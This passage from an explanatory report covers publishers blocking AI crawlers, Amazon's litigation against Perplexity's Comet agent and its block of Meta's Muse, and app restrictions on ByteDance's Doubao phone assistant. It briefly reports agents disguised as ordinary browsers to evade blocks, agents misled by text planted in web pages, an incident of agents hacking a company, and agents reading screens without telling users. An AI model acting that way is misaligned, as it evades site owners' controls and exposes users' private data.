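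The researchers used old copies of robots.txt to find the week in which each publisher first blocked an AI crawler. Most did so in mid-to-late 2023. The main analysis covers 12 weeks before each block and 6 weeks after, and ends before May 2024 to avoid the effect of Google's summaries. Three sources of traffic data gave similar estimates:

| Traffic data | What it measures | Estimated effect of blocking | Range of uncertainty |
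|---|---|---|---|
| SimilarWeb | Estimated visits worldwide | −7.1% | −13.1% to −0.7% |
| Semrush | Estimated visits, with an attempt to remove bots | −6.7% | −13.5% to +0.7% |
| Comscore | Browsing by a panel of US households | −6.3% | −13.9% to +2.1% |

The Comscore row matters most for advertising income because it measures human visits. A fall in the other two rows could partly reflect the loss of bots the publisher had just blocked. The Comscore estimate is also the least certain of the three, and its range includes no effect. With a second statistical method, the estimated loss of human visits was only 1.8%.

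Zhao and Berman checked several other explanations. Traffic at the two groups of publishers had moved in parallel before the blocks, and falling traffic did not predict which publishers would block next. Of the 24 publishers in the main sample that blocked AI crawlers, 19 made no other change to robots.txt at the time. When the researchers assigned false blocking dates at random, the apparent effects centred on zero.

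The speed of the loss is harder to explain. Zhao and Berman think AI systems mentioned these publishers less often, so fewer people thought of visiting them. But blocking a training crawler doesn't affect models already trained on a publisher's articles, and new models take months to train and release. Blocking fetchers could have an immediate effect, but AI systems sent publishers few visitors before May 2024. A 7% loss within six weeks seems large for either kind of block to cause. Over a longer period, the estimates stayed negative but became statistically indistinguishable from zero after about 20 weeks.

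The effect may also depend on a site's size. Using Semrush data, Zhao and Berman estimated a 6.7% loss for the 50 largest news sites, a 3.4% loss for those ranked 51 to 100, and a 1.7% gain for those ranked 101 to 500. The estimates are less certain for smaller sites. The range for the last group runs from a 9.3% loss to a 13.9% gain, so the data cannot rule out losses for small publishers. Comscore's panel suggests slightly larger losses for medium-sized sites than for the largest ones.

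By contrast, Josh London, who heads Reuters' professional business, told Digiday that its site traffic hadn't fallen since the switch to an allowlist. The change was only weeks old, and without a comparison group nobody can tell whether traffic would otherwise have grown. Reuters was also one of the 24 publishers in the study that had already blocked AI crawlers, so its allowlist extended an existing policy. It had spent two years working out which bots it could refuse without losing revenue.

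The study covers crawlers that identified themselves in 2023 and early 2024, when few people had an agent that could browse, so it provides little evidence about the effect of blocking AI agents today. AI systems now send publishers more visitors, so blocking could do more harm, though it could also be more worthwhile because these systems answer more questions without a visit. A publisher can reduce its risk by refusing training crawlers and admitting search crawlers and fetchers, as Reuters does with OpenAI's.

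Publishers have also changed the pages that people see. Compared with leading retail sites, news sites had about 50% more advertising and tracking components per page after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Zhao and Berman suggest that publishers were trying to recover lost income. That would mean the remaining human readers see more advertising because other readers have left.

### Charging for crawls or answers

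A publisher can also charge AI companies for access. In July 2025, Cloudflare began testing Pay Per Crawl, which uses the web response code 402, "Payment Required". When a crawler requests a page, the site can return this code instead of the article, and the crawler's operator can then pay or go without the article. Cloudflare added more flexible pricing in December 2025.

A year after the launch, Cloudflare gave up charging for each crawl in favour of paying publishers when their content contributes to an AI answer, PPC Land reports. *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline to pay up* (Constantin, 2026) also describes payment for content that shapes an answer. Cloudflare's *AI Crawl Control* lists charging crawlers as a private beta, open only to selected customers.

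Payment per answer would pay publishers each time an AI company reuses a fetched page in an answer. For example, if one fetch serves ten people, the publisher earns 1 cent at a rate of 1 cent per crawl, or 10 cents at 1 cent per answer. However, publishers can count crawls in their own records, while they depend on the AI company to disclose which articles it used in an answer. Many answers also draw on several publishers, so someone has to decide how to divide the money.

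Cloudflare's anniversary report gives no figure for what Pay Per Crawl has earned. Weiss and colleagues instead count more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023. They argue that blocking made content scarce and so led to better deals, but they don't compare publishers that blocked with similar ones that didn't. They also concede that licensing is unlikely to replace all the income publishers are losing from referrals, advertising and affiliate links.

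If blocking does reduce the news site's visits by 7%, the site loses $4.20 of every $60. At 1 cent per crawl, it would need 420 paid crawls for every 1,000 human visits it used to receive to break even, before counting any savings on servers. Large publishers might recover that much through a negotiated licence. Search Engine Journal's *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers* points out that Reuters already had a newswire business and licensing deals, while a small publisher that blocks crawlers may get no offers to negotiate.

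Publishers are trying to bargain together. The SPUR Coalition, which is writing shared standards for licensing and content protection, grew to 36 organisations in June 2026. Zhao and Berman suggest that some publishers may accept less traffic now to gain a stronger position in later negotiations. If so, a short-term loss doesn't show that blocking was a mistake, though the publisher has to survive until an AI company agrees to pay.

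### The effect on web archives

Blocks aimed at AI companies also affect archives. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine saves copies of web pages so people can see what they contained on a given date. By April 2026, 241 sites were blocking its crawler, including 23 news organisations such as *The New York Times* and *USA Today* (Lozo, 2026, *News outlets like NYT and USA Today are blocking the Internet Archive*). The publishers fear that AI companies will train on the archived copies instead of licensing the originals.

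The fear is plausible, because refusing a training crawler achieves little if the same articles are freely available elsewhere. Mark Graham, the Wayback Machine's director, responds that it has controls to prevent bulk extraction. Publishers can keep their own archives, but an independent copy lets readers check whether an outlet has quietly revised a story. Some outlets that block the Archive use it in their own reporting. More than 100 media workers have signed a letter supporting it. Graham was reportedly negotiating to regain access.

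Allowlists could make the problem worse, since they exclude an archive unless the publisher remembers to add it. It would also be hard for an archive's crawler to pass tests like those at Reuters, because the archive pays for no licence, sends few readers, and doesn't help run the site or sell advertising. Researchers also lose evidence when publishers block archives. Zhao and Berman, for example, used the Wayback Machine to count the pages publishers produced each year. In their sample, three News Corp sites, including the *New York Post*, added archiving crawlers to their robots.txt files in the same period that they blocked AI bots.

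## Amazon's attempts to exclude Perplexity and Meta

Publishers mostly use software to block AI bots, but Amazon has also gone to court. In November 2025 it sued Perplexity to stop Comet's built-in agent from shopping in customers' Amazon accounts. In August 2026 an appeals court lifted an early ban on the agent. The next month Amazon used its own terms of use to block Meta's Muse. Because Amazon earns commission as well as advertising fees, its motives are harder to work out than a news site's.

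### The lawsuit and the March injunction

Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* reports Amazon's claim that it and Perplexity agreed in 2024 to pause agentic shopping, and that Perplexity later brought it back by disguising Comet's agent as an ordinary Chrome browser. Amazon told Perplexity before and after Comet's launch that the agent could not use its store. It also tried to block the agent technically and sent a letter demanding that Perplexity stop.

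Perplexity chose not to give the agent its own user-agent string, a label that would have let Amazon detect when a customer had switched the agent on. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) places this choice at the core of the dispute. Amazon had said that the label would let it block the agent, so Perplexity had an obvious reason not to supply one.

Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025, accusing it of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for someone, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025). It relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the US federal law against unauthorised access to computers, and on a similar Californian law. Amazon also asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that bans conduct while a case is under way. To get one, a company must show that it will probably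 win, that it would otherwise suffer "irreparable" harm (generally, harm that a later payment could not put right), and that the ban would be fair to both sides and serve the public interest.

Judge Maxine Chesney granted the injunction on 9 March 2026. The order barred Perplexity from using AI agents to enter Amazon's systems and from creating or using Amazon accounts for that purpose, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). Perplexity also had to destroy the Amazon data its agents had collected.

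The order was due to start on 17 March but never took effect, because the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, put it on hold until it had decided Perplexity's appeal (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

Chesney had relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2016. Power ran a website that combined people's social media accounts, and it had promotional messages sent through Facebook with its users' permission. Power carried on after Facebook told it to stop, and the court held it liable under the CFAA. Chesney likewise reasoned that an Amazon customer's permission is not enough once Amazon has refused.

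There was a reasonable case for this decision. A district judge has to follow the appeals court's precedents, and Amazon had refused Perplexity in writing, as Facebook had refused Power. Perplexity's servers were also receiving private customer data. Chesney thought the question was close, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). But her written order was short, and the legal blogger Kieran McCarthy called it "a shockingly poor effort". In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), he complains that it ignored the most unusual fact in the case, that the agent acted on a customer's instructions.

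The appeal judges lifted the injunction on 4 August, although they had not seemed eager to overrule Chesney at the hearing on 11 June. They pushed back there when Perplexity compared a request to Comet with a search in Safari or Chrome, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity's Bid for AI Bot Access to Amazon Raises Eyebrows* (2026).

### Who "accesses" Amazon when an agent shops

Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) sets out what Amazon had to show, which was that Perplexity:

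1. intentionally accessed a computer,
2. without permission or beyond the permission it had,
3. and so obtained information
4. from a "protected computer", a term that covers any computer used in interstate commerce,
5. causing losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

Amazon had shown enough loss in the district court, and the appeal turned on the first item. The judges took their definition of "access" from *Van Buren v. United States*, a 2021 Supreme Court case. It means entering a computer system or a particular part of one, such as a file or a database. They therefore had to decide who enters Amazon's computers when Comet shops there, and they looked at what each machine does:

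1. A customer asks Comet's agent to find a product on Amazon.
2. The browser on the customer's computer requests a page from Amazon's servers and displays it.
3. The agent takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
4. Perplexity's servers reply with an instruction, such as which button to click.
5. The agent carries out the instruction in the customer's browser, which then sends Amazon its next request.

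Only the second and fifth steps reach Amazon, and in both the request comes from the customer's computer. The judges took this description largely from a brief by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, and its partners, and concluded that "Perplexity itself does not directly communicate with Amazon's servers".

The judges also rejected the possibility that Perplexity enters Amazon's computers indirectly, with the agent as its tool. Judge Milan Smith wrote for the court that "it is the user who 'accesses' Amazon's computers", with the agent's help. Perplexity did not enter them merely by receiving screenshots and sending instructions. The agent could not be the one gaining access either, because the CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, and the agent is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

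The definition of "whoever" that the court cited includes companies, so Perplexity could break the law by using a tool. The point about persons therefore leaves open whose tool the agent is, and the path of the messages doesn't fully settle that either. If a criminal took over a stranger's laptop and used it to break into a bank's computers, the criminal's own machine would never contact the bank, but few people would blame the laptop's owner. Comet's customers differ from that owner because they asked for the shopping, so the ruling depends on their request as well as on the use of their computers.

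Courts have divided responsibility between a company and its customers before, and Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and commented on the ruling alongside McCarthy, gives two examples. In *Cablevision*, a company ran a remote video recorder, and the court held that its customers made the copies because they pressed the button. In *Ticketmaster v. RMG*, as Goldman understands it, ticket brokers ran RMG's software themselves, while RMG passed their requests through its own network addresses to make them harder to block. Ticketmaster won. Goldman concludes that an AI company could become legally responsible if it helps its users enough, but that how much help that would take is not yet known.

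### How the court dealt with *Power Ventures*

The appeal judges did not overrule the precedent behind Chesney's decision. They noted that *Power Ventures* was mostly about whether Power had permission. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) explains that the earlier court had assumed, with little analysis, that Power accessed Facebook's servers. Power's own systems had also caused messages to go out on Facebook without first passing through a user's computer.

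Perplexity's Comet agent differed from the browser extension in the leading case on the other side, *Meta v. BrandTotal*. In 2022, a district court found that the extension hadn't accessed Meta's servers, because it only collected data that Meta had already sent to the user. Comet's agent also clicks and buys. But in both cases the software company's servers never contacted the website, and the judges treated that as decisive.

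Because the judges decided that Perplexity did not access Amazon's computers, they did not need to decide whether a customer's permission outweighs a website's refusal. Chesney's answer to that question could still apply to a company that does access a website itself.

The judges were also reluctant to extend the CFAA because the wording that lets companies sue also lets prosecutors seek prison sentences. Under the "rule of lenity", courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity were breaking into Amazon's computers, its customers might be guilty of helping, and the judges doubted that Congress meant to criminalise shopping with an AI agent. Amazon's claim under Californian law failed for the same reason as its federal claim. The Californian law defines "access" more broadly, but liability still depends on which person gained access or caused it.

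Civil liberties groups had their own reasons to welcome the decision. EFF argues that large companies use the CFAA to bully developers of helpful tools. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents* calls the decision a win for journalists and researchers who study online platforms, because they too use software to collect information. Trade groups for retailers, news publishers and airlines also filed briefs, which suggests that many businesses expected the outcome to affect them.

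### The harm Amazon claimed

The judges also found little evidence that Amazon would suffer irreparable harm. Amazon had argued that the agent might not choose the best product or price, which would make shopping on its site worse. The judges considered this more abstract than the damage to a shop's reputation when a customer receives the wrong product. They added that customers who chose to use the agent would blame it for a poor choice.

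The judges called Amazon's other argument, about security, weak because Amazon had offered limited evidence that the agent created a risk for it. Bristows' *Agentic AI* raises the question of whether they would have decided differently if the hearing had taken place after OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Perhaps they would have taken the general danger more seriously, but an incident with another company's agents is poor evidence about Comet.

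Neither of these harms is lost advertising income, but advertising may still have mattered to Amazon. A company can usually recover lost income as damages after a trial, so lost income is a poor argument for an urgent ban. Amazon's lawyers therefore had good reason to emphasise security and reputation, whatever the company's motive was.

On the public interest, Smith wrote that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

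### Amazon's request for a rehearing

Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit on 18 August to rehear the appeal before 11 judges, arguing that the original three judges had applied the wrong standard in reviewing Chesney's decision. An appeals court normally overturns an injunction only if the district judge got the law wrong or applied it unreasonably. Amazon didn't want a decision it considered flawed to "occupy the field" when there was so little other case law, according to Mealey's' *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review* (2026).

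Amazon's better argument was that customers decide very little. A customer might say only "order paper towels", and Perplexity's software would then choose to enter Amazon, log in with the customer's stored details and click through the secured pages. "Perplexity made all the decisions and took all the actions," Amazon wrote in the petition (quoted in MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*).

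This objection concerns the weakest point in the ruling. If customers are responsible because they made the request, it matters whether they asked to visit Amazon. The ruling fits best when someone tells the agent to find a product on Amazon, as in the court's example. But someone who stores their Amazon password in a shopping browser has little reason to be surprised when it shops there, and people who send a human assistant to buy paper towels don't usually name the shop either.

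The court turned Amazon down on 10 September, leaving the August ruling in place, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported. The lawsuit continues in San Francisco. The appeal judges decided only that, on the evidence so far, Amazon would probably lose on its computer access claims.

### What other agents can expect

Smith's opinion limits the ruling to "access" under the CFAA and to the way Comet's agent interacted with Amazon. The details of an agent's design therefore matter a good deal:

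| How the agent works | Which computer contacts the website | Position under the CFAA |
|---|---|---|
| It runs on the customer's computer and follows the customer's request, like Comet's | The customer's | The AI company probably has not "accessed" the website |
| It runs on the customer's computer, but acts with much more independence or under tighter control by the AI company | The customer's | Open |
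| It runs in a browser on the AI company's servers | The AI company's | Open, and closer to *Power Ventures* |

The ruling also binds only courts within the Ninth Circuit, which was the first federal appeals court to consider the question.

Wilson Sonsini advises AI companies to avoid direct connections between their servers and the websites their agents visit. If they follow this advice, more agents will run on customers' computers, where they are hardest for websites to detect. A ruling about hacking may therefore encourage the design that is hardest for websites to block by technical means.

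Amazon can still bring other claims. It could claim trespass to chattels, arguing that an agent interferes with its servers, or it could argue that Perplexity induces customers to break their contracts with Amazon. Another federal law, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, restricts getting around technical protections. The court did not decide any of these questions.

### Terms of use as a substitute

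The most obvious substitute for the CFAA is a contract. The appeal judges said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access to its site through its terms of service for users.

A website has won on a contract claim before. hiQ collected data from public LinkedIn profiles, and the Ninth Circuit held in 2022 that this was not access "without authorization" under the CFAA. Later that year, a district court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by collecting the data and using fake profiles. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban, according to Ropes & Gray.

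Perplexity's position is different because the rules on agents in Amazon's Conditions of Use are addressed to Amazon's users. IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* points out that the rules cover people who "use, allow, enable, or cause the deployment of an Agent", and argues that if anyone is breaking them, it is customers. Amazon can sue those customers or close their accounts, but that would punish people for shopping at Amazon. The contract is therefore most useful to Amazon for justifying technical blocks or supporting a claim that an AI company caused customers to break it.

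Goldman worries that if websites rely more on their terms, people could face legal trouble for everyday browsing unless they check the rules of each site they visit. Goldman also sees the argument for Amazon, which clearly said that it didn't want Perplexity's agent, and asks why the law shouldn't support that choice.

### How Amazon blocked Muse

Meta launched Muse in September 2026 and advertised that the agent could make purchases its user authorised. Amazon had asked Meta to leave its store out of the service, but Meta declined. Bishop (2026) reported in *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* that Amazon was blocking the agent by 20 September. When Muse tries to shop on Amazon, the site now displays a pop-up message that the agent is not authorised to use it.

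According to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), Amazon's two main complaints were that Muse didn't disclose that it was an agent or which company ran it, and that it captured customers' login details. An Amazon spokesman told Forbes that such services should operate openly and "respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate".

When Meta launched Muse, before Amazon's complaint became public, it said that the agent runs on a virtual computer in Meta's cloud and can't directly access a user's password or payment details. Users give their login details to a separate secure store, and the AI model never receives them.

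The two accounts could both be true, although TechSpot considers them partly contradictory. Meta's description means that the model can't reveal a password if someone tricks it. But the password has still gone to Meta, which is what Amazon objects to. A customer who uses Muse has to trust Meta's storage as well as Amazon's, and Amazon can't control how well Meta protects the password.

*Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (Manic, 2026) gives two reasons why Amazon fell back on its Conditions of Use: Muse doesn't give a name that a robots.txt rule could address, and "the CFAA was gone". The first reason is sound, but the second is overstated.

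Comet's agent works through the customer's own computer, but Muse runs in Meta's cloud, so Meta's computers presumably contact Amazon's servers directly. The August ruling did not decide whether the CFAA permits that arrangement, and Amazon may have a better CFAA case against Meta than it had against Perplexity. Meta could reply that its customers choose what Muse does, and that a rented cloud computer is as much their tool as a laptop.

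Muse is also easier to block because it runs in the cloud, so its requests come from a data centre. Amazon therefore needed a court's help less than it did with Comet, whose agent had kept shopping despite Amazon's technical blocks.

TechSpot reports that Amazon is also working to block agents from Google and OpenAI. This casts some doubt on whether Amazon's main objection is that agents don't identify themselves, because Google-Agent gives its name and OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests. However, both companies have several agents, and OpenAI's Atlas browser can look like an ordinary customer's, so Amazon may be targeting the ones that don't identify themselves.

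### How much advertising Amazon could lose

Perplexity has argued from the start that the lawsuit was about advertising. It told the court that Amazon wanted to suppress a competing product that undermines Amazon's advertising and its efforts to sell customers more than they came for. Law360 reported that Perplexity said in its appeal that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with ads. Because Perplexity was the defendant, its claims show only that the motive is plausible enough to argue.

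The amount of money involved makes it more plausible. Amazon earned $68 billion from advertising in 2025, around 10% of its total revenue, according to Forbes figures cited by TechSpot. Amazon doesn't report its advertising profit separately, but advertising's share of operating profit is probably well above 10%, because showing a sponsored listing costs far less than storing and delivering a product. At an illustrative margin of 40%, advertising would bring in about $27 billion of operating profit a year.

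Suppose agents took over 1% of the shopping that brings in this advertising revenue, and that Amazon earned no advertising fees from them:

$68 billion × 1% = $680 million a year

The actual loss would be smaller, because Amazon would keep its commission on whatever the agents bought and some of its advertising appears outside the store. Nobody has published the share of Amazon's visits that come from agents, but even a small share would give the company a reason to spend on lawyers and bot detection.

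Advertising explains Amazon's demand that agents identify themselves less well. If an agent looks like a person and clicks a sponsored listing, Amazon may charge the seller as usual, so the agent may do no immediate harm to Amazon's advertising income. Once the agent identifies itself, Amazon can hardly go on billing for its clicks. If Amazon cared only about short-term advertising sales, it would have little reason to demand identification. The demand makes more sense if Amazon wants to keep agents out altogether, or fears that sellers will pay less once they suspect that software is clicking.

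### Amazon's own assistant and its customer data

Amazon also competes with these companies. GeekWire reported in 2026 that Amazon had combined its shopping assistant, Rufus, with its voice assistant, Alexa. Amazon's Buy for Me feature uses its own software to buy from other shops. In January 2026 Amazon told Chesney that its shopping agent differs from Perplexity's and that comparing the two distracted from the real issues, according to Mealey's *Amazon, Perplexity Wage Battle Over Importance Of Agentic AI Shopping Bots* (2026).

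Amazon's paper towels example shows what it could lose to a rival assistant. Amazon gets the sale in the example because Perplexity's software chooses it. But a customer who doesn't name a shop leaves the choice to Perplexity, which could send the next order to Walmart. Amazon would then lose its commission as well as the advertising revenue. Customers who use Amazon's own assistant are much less likely to buy elsewhere without Amazon's involvement, so Amazon would have a reason to exclude rival assistants even if it sold no advertising.

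Amazon may also want to keep collecting data on how people shop. Amir Sarhangi, the founder of Skyfire, which builds payment systems for AI agents, told PYMNTS that Amazon has always seen what people browse, abandon and return to (*Perplexity's Agents Crash Amazon's Gate and Spark a Legal Showdown*). With agents, he said, "they lose that view until checkout".

Amazon can still collect data when a customer shops through a browser agent such as Comet's, because the agent searches Amazon and opens product pages in the customer's account, where Amazon can record each step. But those steps reflect how Perplexity's software chooses, so Amazon learns less about what tempts the customer. This makes the data less useful for choosing advertisements, so Amazon's data and advertising motives for excluding such agents overlap.

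### The security reasons

Amazon's stated reasons deserve more weight than Perplexity gives them. An agent that shops in a logged-in account can see names, addresses and past orders, and Comet sends screenshots of what it sees to Perplexity's servers. Chesney considered this transfer of private data when granting the injunction. Agents can also mistake text planted in a web page for an instruction, which is more dangerous when the agent can spend money. Amazon called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" when it asked for the rehearing, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*.

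The judges found in August that Amazon had submitted limited evidence of a risk to itself. That doesn't rule out these dangers, because much of the risk falls on customers, who chose to use the agent but may not understand what it sends to its maker. If a fraudulent order follows, Amazon may still have to deal with the complaint and the refund.

Security concerns alone don't easily explain a complete refusal. Amazon told Perplexity to stay away before Comet launched, and it asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from Muse entirely. Bishop and TechSpot report no offer to admit either agent if it passed a security review. A cautious company might refuse all agents until the technology matures, but it could also say what an agent would have to do to gain access.

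### What would separate the motives

Security, advertising and competition all give Amazon a reason to block an undeclared agent in a customer's account, so the blocks so far can't distinguish between them. Other situations could. The table shows what each motive would lead Amazon to do if it were the only one:

| Situation | Security | Advertising | Protecting its own assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
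| An agent identifies itself and passes a security review | Admit | Refuse or charge | Refuse |
| An agent reads public product pages without logging in | Admit | Refuse or charge | Refuse |
| A person chooses a product on Amazon, and an agent only places the order | Refuse unless it passes a review | Admit | Probably refuse |
| An agent shows its user Amazon's sponsored listings | Makes no difference | Admit | Refuse |

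The second and third situations are especially useful because Amazon would block agents at different stages depending on whether it was protecting security or advertising. Most of the security risk arises after login, where an agent can see private data and spend money, while most of the advertising appears earlier, when the shopper is searching. Security would therefore be the better explanation if Amazon opened its search pages to agents but kept them away from the checkout, and advertising would be the better explanation if it did the reverse.

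Amazon's spokesman said agents should operate openly and respect a shop's decision not to take part, and that principle applies equally to Buy for Me, Amazon's own agent. If Buy for Me identifies itself to other shops and stays away when they refuse, Amazon looks sincere. If it doesn't, competition becomes a more likely explanation for Amazon's attempts to exclude other companies' agents.

The evidence so far suggests that Amazon wants to control which agents enter its store, not just to have them identify themselves. Amazon wanted Perplexity's agent to carry a label so that Amazon could block it, and it asked Meta to leave before complaining publicly about Muse's conduct. Advertising makes that control more valuable, but so do customer data and Amazon's own assistant, and no public evidence shows which matters most.

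The lawsuit could provide better evidence if it continues towards trial, because each side can then demand the other's internal documents. Perplexity has good reason to ask for what Amazon's managers wrote about advertising when they decided to keep Comet out.

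## The Doubao phone assistant and China's large apps

On 1 December 2025, ByteDance, which owns TikTok and its Chinese counterpart Douyin, released a preview of its Doubao phone assistant in China. The assistant was built into the system of the Nubia M153, a ZTE phone, and could read the screen and operate other companies' apps. Within days, WeChat, Alipay, Taobao and two large banks had restricted it. ByteDance tried again in September 2026 with a second phone and a procedure that lets apps refuse the assistant.

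ByteDance's demonstration video showed the assistant comparing prices across shopping apps and booking a restaurant, according to Caixin's *ByteDance Riles Smartphone Ecosystem With AI Pitch* (2025). The owner only had to say what they wanted. The assistant worked in the shopping apps Taobao, JD.com and Pinduoduo, the review app Dianping, the social app Xiaohongshu and the travel app Trip.com.

### How the apps responded

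WeChat, the Tencent app that much of China uses for messages and payments, showed the phone's owners a message about an abnormal "login environment" and logged them out. *WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent* (Li, Lv and Zheng, 2025) reported that the apps of Agricultural Bank of China and China Construction Bank told customers to switch the assistant off before continuing. In Alibaba's apps, including Taobao and the ticket seller Damai, users encountered crashes, forced logouts and tests to prove they were human, according to DoNews' *第二代豆包手机开售，智能体手机到了交卷时间* (2026). Alibaba's payment app, Alipay, and Tencent's game Honor of Kings also restricted the assistant.

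WeChat said it had done nothing deliberate and that its security controls might have reacted to the assistant. That is possible, since such controls are designed to detect software imitating a person. But Tencent has a record of defending WeChat against other companies. According to Caixin, Tencent reported Huawei to regulators in 2017 over a phone that suggested restaurants based on WeChat conversations, and in 2020 it blocked links from Alibaba's and ByteDance's office apps. The banks appear to have acted more deliberately, because their warnings told customers which tool to turn off.

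ByteDance made concessions in stages. On 3 December it denied any hacking and said the assistant would not make payments or pass identity checks for the user. It then stopped the assistant from operating WeChat. On 5 December it announced limits on the assistant's use in banking and payment apps and some games, and on the automatic collection of points and rewards. China Daily (2025) reported that the company also asked for clearer rules and objected to a "one-size-fits-all approach" that would deny people the right to use AI.

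The limit on rewards is the one most closely connected to advertising. Many Chinese apps give people points or coupons for opening them every day, hoping they will stay and look around. If an agent collects the points, the app gives away the reward without getting the person's attention.

### What changes when the agent is part of the phone

Android, the operating system on most Chinese phones, normally keeps apps apart, so a shopping app can't read what a banking app shows or press its buttons. An agent can get around this separation in two ways.

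One is through accessibility services, which let people with disabilities control a phone by voice or have the screen read aloud. The user can grant an app this access in the phone's settings. The other is a permission called INJECT_EVENTS, which lets software insert taps and swipes as if a finger had made them. Phone makers normally reserve it for their own system software, so ByteDance needed ZTE's agreement. With this permission, the assistant orders a taxi roughly as follows:

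1. The owner asks for a car to the office.
2. The assistant captures the screen and sends the image to ByteDance's servers.
3. The AI model there chooses the next action, such as pressing "Order".
4. The phone inserts a tap at that spot.
5. The taxi app reacts as it would to a finger and contacts its own company's servers. The loop then repeats.

A website's usual tools for controlling agents don't work on the assistant, because the taxi app makes the request from the customer's own phone, with the app's usual user-agent string. The assistant itself requests no web address, so there is no request for a robots.txt rule to cover, no agent's user-agent string to block, and nothing for the agent to sign with Web Bot Auth.

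An app has an advantage over a website because it runs on the phone and can check the model. Only one model, the M153, had the assistant at first, so an app could restrict every M153 without identifying any artificial taps. That would also affect owners who were using the app by hand. Telling the assistant's taps from the owner's is much harder. *China's Agentic AI Controversy* (Sacks, 2026) says that banks could not distinguish the agent's actions from the customer's, which made fraud harder to catch.

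The assistant also raised concrete privacy concerns. In a video that spread widely in China, a user found their bank balance visible on other devices logged in to Doubao. ByteDance had said that it did not store screen content in the cloud or train on it. The video and the statement could both be accurate if Doubao copied the assistant's written answers, rather than its screenshots, between devices, but that would hardly reassure customers. The problem was not confined to ByteDance. Sacks describes a Chinese study of six phones with AI agents, which found that agents used accessibility permissions to read everything on the screen without telling the user. Some agents left the permission on after ordering a taxi.

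The phone maker has to grant the deeper access, so it too can block the assistant. Honor, Samsung and OPPO all held talks with ByteDance that failed, according to Huxiu's *「豆包二代手机」幕后* (2026). Large phone makers mostly want their own assistants to have that access. ZTE had less to lose from a deal because its share of the phone market had collapsed.

### Was it about advertising?

The case fits the forecast that large platforms would resist agents that operate apps through the screen, but it is less clear that they did so to protect their advertising.

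Several people close to the industry think apps block agents for commercial reasons. DoNews argues that people who leave a task to Doubao stop opening the apps, which then lose traffic, data and the full-screen advertisements that many Chinese apps show on opening. Pradeep Reddy Varakantham, a computer scientist at Singapore Management University, makes a similar point in the university's *Why ByteDance's AI Phone Hit a Wall* and suggests that agents could pay for access or share revenue. *你的AI助手要被App挡在门外？* (Ning, 2026) reports that two lawyers at a seminar at Fudan University in Shanghai said commercial interest was the real reason for blocking agents and security was often just the public one. These are informed opinions, but none of them rests on a company's internal documents or accounts.

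The immediate loss was certainly small. ByteDance and ZTE sold at most 30,000 of the first phones. Suppose each owner had been worth a generous 500 yuan a year in advertising to one app, and the assistant removed all of it:

30,000 × 500 yuan = 15 million yuan a year, or about $2.1 million

The Doubao phone assistant alone would barely affect Tencent and Alibaba. If they were protecting their advertising, they were acting against other assistants that might follow. The six largest Chinese phone makers' own assistants had 535 million users in September 2025, according to Caixin, and might one day do what Doubao did.

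The list of companies that objected also suggests motives other than lost advertising. The two banks earn their money from loans and fees, but they acted as fast as the advertising-funded apps. When ByteDance later invited apps to refuse, the AI assistants Kimi and DeepSeek did so. They compete directly with Doubao, which explains their refusal better than lost advertising does.

Alipay and the delivery company Meituan both restricted the first Doubao phone, but they are among the first partners of the STEPX Neo, an agent phone from the Chinese AI company StepFun. That phone has no date for mass production, so the partnership has required little of them so far. Still, it suggests that they object less to agents in general than to one that a powerful rival launches without their agreement. Doubao's owner, ByteDance, sells goods and restaurant deals through Douyin, while StepFun has no shop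 to send people to.

Alibaba and Tencent were also building agents inside their own apps. The assistant in Alibaba's Alipay app, for instance, can order food and use financial services through small programs that other businesses run within the app, so customers never leave it. Like Amazon, both companies therefore had their own assistants to protect as well as their advertising.

ByteDance isn't neutral either, because it also depends on advertising, chiefly in Douyin. It loses little by letting Doubao operate Douyin, since the customer stays with ByteDance. Letting in an Alibaba agent that worked the same way would be a better test of its belief in users' rights. Doubao can also bring in business. In one official video, a user points the camera at a room and asks for a cabinet under 1,000 yuan, and Doubao finds suitable products in an online shop. Whoever controls that choice could favour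 Douyin's sellers. Sacks mentions a proposal to regulate agents as gatekeepers, which could stop Doubao from steering people to Douyin's shop.

### A second phone that asks first

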